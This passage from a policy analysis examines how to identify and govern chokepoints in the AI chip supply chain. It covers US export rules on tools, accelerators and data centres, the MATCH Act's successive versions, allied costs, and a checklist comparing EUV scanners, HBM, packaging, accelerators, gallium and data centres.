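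Most published tests have been easier than a test on later events. O'Clery and colleagues compared their network with other networks, and Fessina and colleagues compared estimated risk with simulated risk. Hur and Samtani (2026) came closest in *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk*, where they forecast the finances of 116 semiconductor firms.

The researchers built a network of 15,186 companies from a commercial database and added accounts, trade figures, news events and disasters from 2010 to 2024. The model combines each firm's figures with those of its suppliers, customers, owners and home country, and learns a separate weight for each type of relationship. News from two links away enters the model a quarter late. The model then uses overlapping eight-quarter blocks of each firm's history to forecast changes in revenue, inventory and profitability.

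Hur and Samtani tested the model on the six quarters from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. One quarter ahead, its average revenue error was $173.8 million, 23.6 per cent below the $227.5 million of the strongest rival, which used no network. Two quarters ahead, its error was only 4.4 per cent below the best rival's. Adding a simpler network, which doesn't distinguish suppliers from customers, to the strongest one-quarter rival raised that rival's error to $246.2 million one quarter ahead but lowered it from $313.1 million to $295.2 million two quarters ahead. All these figures come from single runs without significance tests. The network also appears to be the same for every quarter, in which case some of its links may date from after the quarters it helped to forecast.

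Even a perfect revenue forecast wouldn't identify chokepoints, because it predicts what will happen to a firm, while a chokepoint depends on what would happen to other firms if that one stopped. A sole supplier with steady sales is easy to forecast, but the forecast wouldn't show that its customers can't do without it. A shortage can even raise the revenue of the firms that cause it, as it did for memory makers in 2026. The choice of firms is also a problem, because each of the 116 needed public accounts for all 60 quarters and at least two known suppliers and two known customers, which excludes a private company such as Zeiss's optics business. Hur and Samtani plan to test their network against actual disruptions next, which would come much closer to testing whether it can identify chokepoints.

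## Turning a ranking into a choice of where to govern

Even if a map of the supply chain passes that kind of test and ranks EUV scanners first, a government can't act on the ranking alone. It needs a legal instrument, such as a licence requirement that covers repairs as well as sales, and the power to use it against the seller. If the seller is abroad, or a partner country's firms make something similar, it also needs other governments to cooperate. It has to consider what the policy would cost companies and countries that aren't the target, and how the target would respond. Trade records contain very little about any of these factors, and a problem with just one can rule out the top-ranked node.

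The first difficulty for American officials is that the scanner is Dutch. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) point out that ASML gives Europe great leverage in chip supply chains. The US government can't simply treat that leverage as its own.

### Which instrument suits which node

A scanner needs constant upkeep, so a government can license its servicing as well as its sale. Chip factories and packaging plants can report what they make and for whom. Accelerators are small and easy to move, so a government has to track them after the sale, through a register or a location check. A data centre stays where it is but its customers change, so the operator has to check who they are.

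| Node | Instrument | Position in the United States, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making tools | Licences for sales and servicing | In force for American firms; a bill to bind allied firms is before Congress |
| Fabrication and packaging | Customer checks and production reports | Checks since January 2025, tighter since November 2026 |
| Accelerators | Licences, registers and location checks | Licences in force; location checks before Congress |
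| Data centres and cloud | Customer checks | In force since November 2026, for Chinese and some other customers |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) was the last substantive update to the tool controls, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. American toolmakers such as KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service tools in China's advanced chip plants, but Dutch and Japanese rules still allow ASML and Tokyo Electron to do so.

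For factories, the main rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It requires a foundry or packaging firm that exports an advanced logic chip to presume the chip is a controlled AI chip unless the firm has specific grounds to think otherwise. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves fewer such grounds for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. But Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a member of the House has called on the government to enforce the customer checks, so the rule may have changed practice less than its text requires.

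These checks still fall short of a regular count of production. If packaging plants reported a million finished accelerators and sellers could account for only 960,000, inspectors would know to look for the other 40,000, though some would be scrap or unsold stock.

American policy on accelerators has been less steady. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial, under which officials normally refuse licenses, to case-by-case review. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to users in the United States. Customs codes don't separate one accelerator from another, so officials have to rely on the seller's count.

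Congress is moving the other way. The AI Overwatch Act is meant to block, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as capable as NVIDIA's Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The Chip Security Act covers chips after they are sold. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March version that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way to verify whether exported chips have gone somewhere illegal. The department could choose location checks or "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that periodic audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrive. That seems right, and location checks avoid the problem, but they don't identify who is using the chips.

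The November rule addresses that gap for one group of users. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. They also have to check who owns their customers. The rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media, and doesn't cover American or European developers, however large their training runs.

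The rule governs cloud computing, a market that looks hard to control because it has many sellers. Nearly all of them need chips from a few American designers, so the US government can attach conditions to the chips. A government can therefore use a concentrated part of the supply chain to monitor a dispersed part further downstream.

### The MATCH Act's way of finding chokepoints

A bill in Congress offers another way to choose chokepoints, without using a network. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would require officials to list the chip-making tools that China can't replace and then press allies to withhold them. Members introduced it on April 2, 2026, and a rewritten version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), followed on April 20.

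The rewritten bill defines "key chokepoint semiconductor manufacturing equipment" by two conditions. American export rules must cover the tool or component, or be able to cover it. Officials must also find that no "country of concern" makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's. The countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus any others that the Secretary of State designates from an existing list.

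This tests only for denial, but in one respect it is better than an HHI. Suppose five allied firms each make a fifth of the world's supply of an etching tool and China makes none. The HHI is only 2,000, but the tool passes because the allies could withhold it together. If instead one allied firm makes 70 per cent of a tool and a Chinese firm makes the other 30 per cent at the same quality, the HHI is 5,800, but the tool fails because China already has its own supply. The test's definition also includes the legal instrument, which would have to be added to a network score afterwards.

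The comparison with the market leader is more doubtful. A Chinese tool could be slower than the leader's and still good enough to make AI chips. The foreign tool would then count as a chokepoint even though withholding it would achieve little. The bill also doesn't define "high volume" or "comparable". The test leaves out how long China would need to catch up, though officials must repeat the review every year for five years.

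Some items are on the list regardless of what the review finds. The original bill named immersion lithography machines, which print with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water and are a generation older than EUV. It also named cryogenic etching tools, cobalt deposition tools and tools for the vertical connections through a chip. The substitute refers to export-control codes instead, and directs officials to consider components including optics, lasers, light sources and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place. The trade records mostly miss the sub-tier suppliers that make these components.

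If officials decide that a suggested component is not a chokepoint, they have to explain their method and certify that the government has no information to the contrary. They need only a supporting analysis to include it, so a cautious official would probably include a doubtful component.

The buyers matter as much as the tools. The original bill's preamble named 15 Chinese companies, including Huawei, SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The substitute drops that list but still covers Chinese toolmakers and advanced chip plants in countries of concern. It also covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by reference to an earlier law. It exempts existing plants in China owned by non-Chinese companies, so officials would need reliable ownership data.

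If allies didn't adopt equivalent controls by a deadline, the bill would require the Commerce Department to extend American jurisdiction to their tools. It would do so largely through foreign direct product rules, which let the United States regulate products made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Any amount of controlled American content would be enough for jurisdiction. The department could lift the controls once an ally complied, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its own.

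A third version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), was written in June for the annual defence bill.

| | April 2 | April 20 | June 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list of chokepoints due | 60 days | 90 days | 90 days, after consulting allies |
| Allies' deadline | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days, with fewer departments' consent |
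| Licence applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Annual list of chokepoints | Goes to Congress | Goes to Congress | Goes to Congress, possibly in confidence |

The amendments softened the bill and gave allies more time. The confidentiality clause also prevents researchers from comparing an official list of chokepoints with their own maps.

The bill's prospects were changing daily in December. On December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the bill was too broad and might have to wait. A day later, The Business Times reported that the House's final version of the defence bill included it, along with the AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. None of the three was law at that point.

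### What allies would pay

The Dutch government has objected to the bill at every stage. In June it lobbied Washington against the bill in the same week that it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). In November it called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister told parliament that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*).

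IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ChinaTalk says servicing tools in China brings in as much as 25 per cent of an allied company's income, but that can't be true of ASML, because its servicing and upgrades worldwide make up only about a quarter of its sales.

CNAS supports the bill but concedes that allies can fairly complain that Washington wants their firms to give up Chinese revenue while American firms may still sell some AI chips in China. It argues that allies also face a coordination problem, because none wants to leave the Chinese market first. A common deadline would help with that.

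Coercion failed in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk considers chip tools a different case, because talks about them have gone on for years and the Netherlands and Japan have already accepted some American claims of jurisdiction. That makes open defiance less likely, but a toolmaker that fears such claims still has a reason to replace its American parts.

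### What transaction records could add

The bill's central question is whether China makes a comparable tool in high volume. Cross-border records can't be used to settle this, because they omit sales within China. A fall in imports could mean that domestic makers sold more or that chip plants bought less. Suppose China's imports of a tool drop from $10 billion to $6 billion a year, and domestic makers sold $2 billion a year before the drop. If total purchases stayed at $12 billion, domestic sales rose to $6 billion, and their share of purchases rose from 17 to 50 per cent. If chip plants had stocked up and needed only $8 billion of tools, domestic sales stayed at $2 billion, and their share rose only to 25 per cent.

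The records would be more useful one step upstream, for tracing the foreign components that Chinese toolmakers buy. Records of sales from Japan, Germany or the United States could show which parts the toolmakers still import, and these backward linkages could add candidates to the bill's list of components. Sales through distributors would hide some of the buyers. The British data also stop in 2023, so officials would need newer records from the exporting countries.

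Monthly totals could also help detect stockpiling. Chinese buyers would have about eight months before the allies' deadline, or ten with an extension. The Commerce Department would have to describe its steps against stockpiling before granting an extension. A jump in shipments of tools or spare parts to China during those months would show that the steps weren't working. The totals don't measure a tool's performance or cover remote servicing. Officials would depend on engineers and on the confidential submissions that the bill invites from industry for that information.

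### How controls change the network

When buyers expect a control, they hoard before it takes effect, which changes the supply-chain map. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* reports that nearly half of ASML's tool shipments in the second quarter of 2024 went to China. But Chinese customers now account for only about a fifth of ASML's revenue. Such hoarding makes a link weighted by sales look stronger at first and weaker later.

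Trade also moves to other countries. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they file reports. Buyers who want to avoid the rule may turn to a sixth country, which would then look like a new centre of demand. When Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, their demand in effect appears in another country's import figures.

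New domestic suppliers have the opposite effect, because they replace imports that would have appeared in the trade records. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment announced an immersion scanner in 2023, and SMIC has been testing a prototype from a firm linked to Huawei. In *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) expected leading Chinese chip-makers to receive a domestically built machine by the end of 2026, though the technology was not yet ready for production.

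Retaliation can cut links elsewhere in the supply chain. China controls exports of some minerals, for example, so a government that plans to deny it scanners should first examine its own dependence on gallium and rare earths. In July, Beijing denounced the three American bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). ChinaTalk suggests that China might respond more mildly to a law than to a presidential order, because the president couldn't bargain the law away, but acknowledges that Beijing may not care about the difference. It also calls the controls almost immutable, although the MATCH Act would expire after five years.

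### Whether controls since 2022 have slowed China

The best evidence that controls work comes from EUV lithography machines. The Netherlands has kept them out of China since 2019, and CNAS reports that China still can't make advanced chips at scale despite spending tens of billions of dollars. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) agrees that controls slowed China but argues that older tools are helping it narrow the gap in AI hardware. CNAS (2025) points out that the number of chips matters as well as their quality, so China can make up for weaker accelerators by using more of them.

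The case that controls sped up substitution is strongest for etching and deposition, where ChinaTalk judges Chinese tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require. CNAS itself accepts that controls intensified China's efforts. But Beijing set out to build its own chip industry in 2015, well before the 2022 controls. Chinese engineers also learn from the foreign tools they buy and the people who service them, so continued sales might have helped substitution too.

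A ban can both speed up China's development of its own tool and leave it without one for years. Suppose China would have made its own version by 2036 if it could have kept importing the tool, but a ban starting in 2024 leads it to finish by 2031. The ban brings substitution forward by five years, but China has no such tool for the seven years from 2024 to 2031. Whether the ban is a success depends on how much those seven years matter for AI.

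Nobody can observe what China would have done without controls, and comparing tools doesn't isolate the controls' effect, because EUV is much harder to copy than etching. The evidence is consistent with a substantial delay in lithography and a smaller, less certain delay elsewhere, which is a reason to choose nodes by how hard they are to reproduce.

Limiting servicing is the largest untested option. Chiu reports that China relies on just 343 DUV machines for advanced chips, and argues that existing American rules allow a response. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) also calls for limits on servicing, and for controls based on what a machine can make rather than what its buyer declares.

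A ban on servicing chipmaking tools in China would probably reduce output rather than end it, at least at first. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the tools would be unusable within a year without foreign help, but ChinaTalk is sceptical. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly employ local engineers in China, who could go on repairing the machines for another employer. Spare parts would be the harder problem, particularly the lasers that DUV machines use up, though a Beijing company might supply those.

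### Six nodes on the checklist

The checklist of requirements can now be applied to the main candidates. The entries below are judgements.

| Node | Indispensable | Few suppliers | Slow to replace | Willing government with jurisdiction | Countable | Tied to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | Yes, for the finest chips | Yes, one | Yes | Yes, the Netherlands with the United States | Yes | Partly; phones need them too |
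| HBM | Yes, for leading accelerators | Three, in two countries | Yes | United States, with South Korean help | Yes, by its makers | Yes |
| Advanced packaging | Yes | Nearly one | Yes | Taiwan and the United States | Yes, by the plants | Mostly |
| Accelerators | Yes, but users can rent | Nearly one designer | Partly | United States, with shifting policy | Yes | Yes |
| Gallium | Yes, for some parts | One country | Partly | China only | By weight, which says little about compute | No |
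| Data centres | Yes | No, many | No | Host countries; the United States through chip licences | Yes | Yes, though many do other work |

EUV scanners are the best target for long-term denial, and a policy of denying them already exists. HBM suits shorter-term denial, because China has no equal supplier yet but is trying to create one. Packaging is the natural place to count production, since processors and memory come together there and one company does most of the packaging. Accelerators suit denial at the point of sale, followed by location checks. Data centres are the place to monitor use. Gallium is a disruption risk that Washington can reduce with stockpiles and new refineries, and only Beijing can use it for denial.

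This differs a good deal from any ranking by score. Betweenness ranks widely used goods such as pumps and steel highly, and the exposure score can miss scanners altogether. HHI does better, with scanners first, but it puts gallium second and cloud computing last of the six. On the checklist, gallium drops out for Washington's purposes. Data centres move up because their operators know who uses the chips, and because licences on the chips give Washington more leverage over operators than their market shares suggest.

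The choice also depends on how soon a policy has to work. Denying a country a scanner today affects how many chips it can make in a few years, while denying a developer an accelerator affects what it can train next year. A government worried about the next generation of AI models would therefore start with accelerators and data centres, even if scanners ranked first on every measure of concentration.
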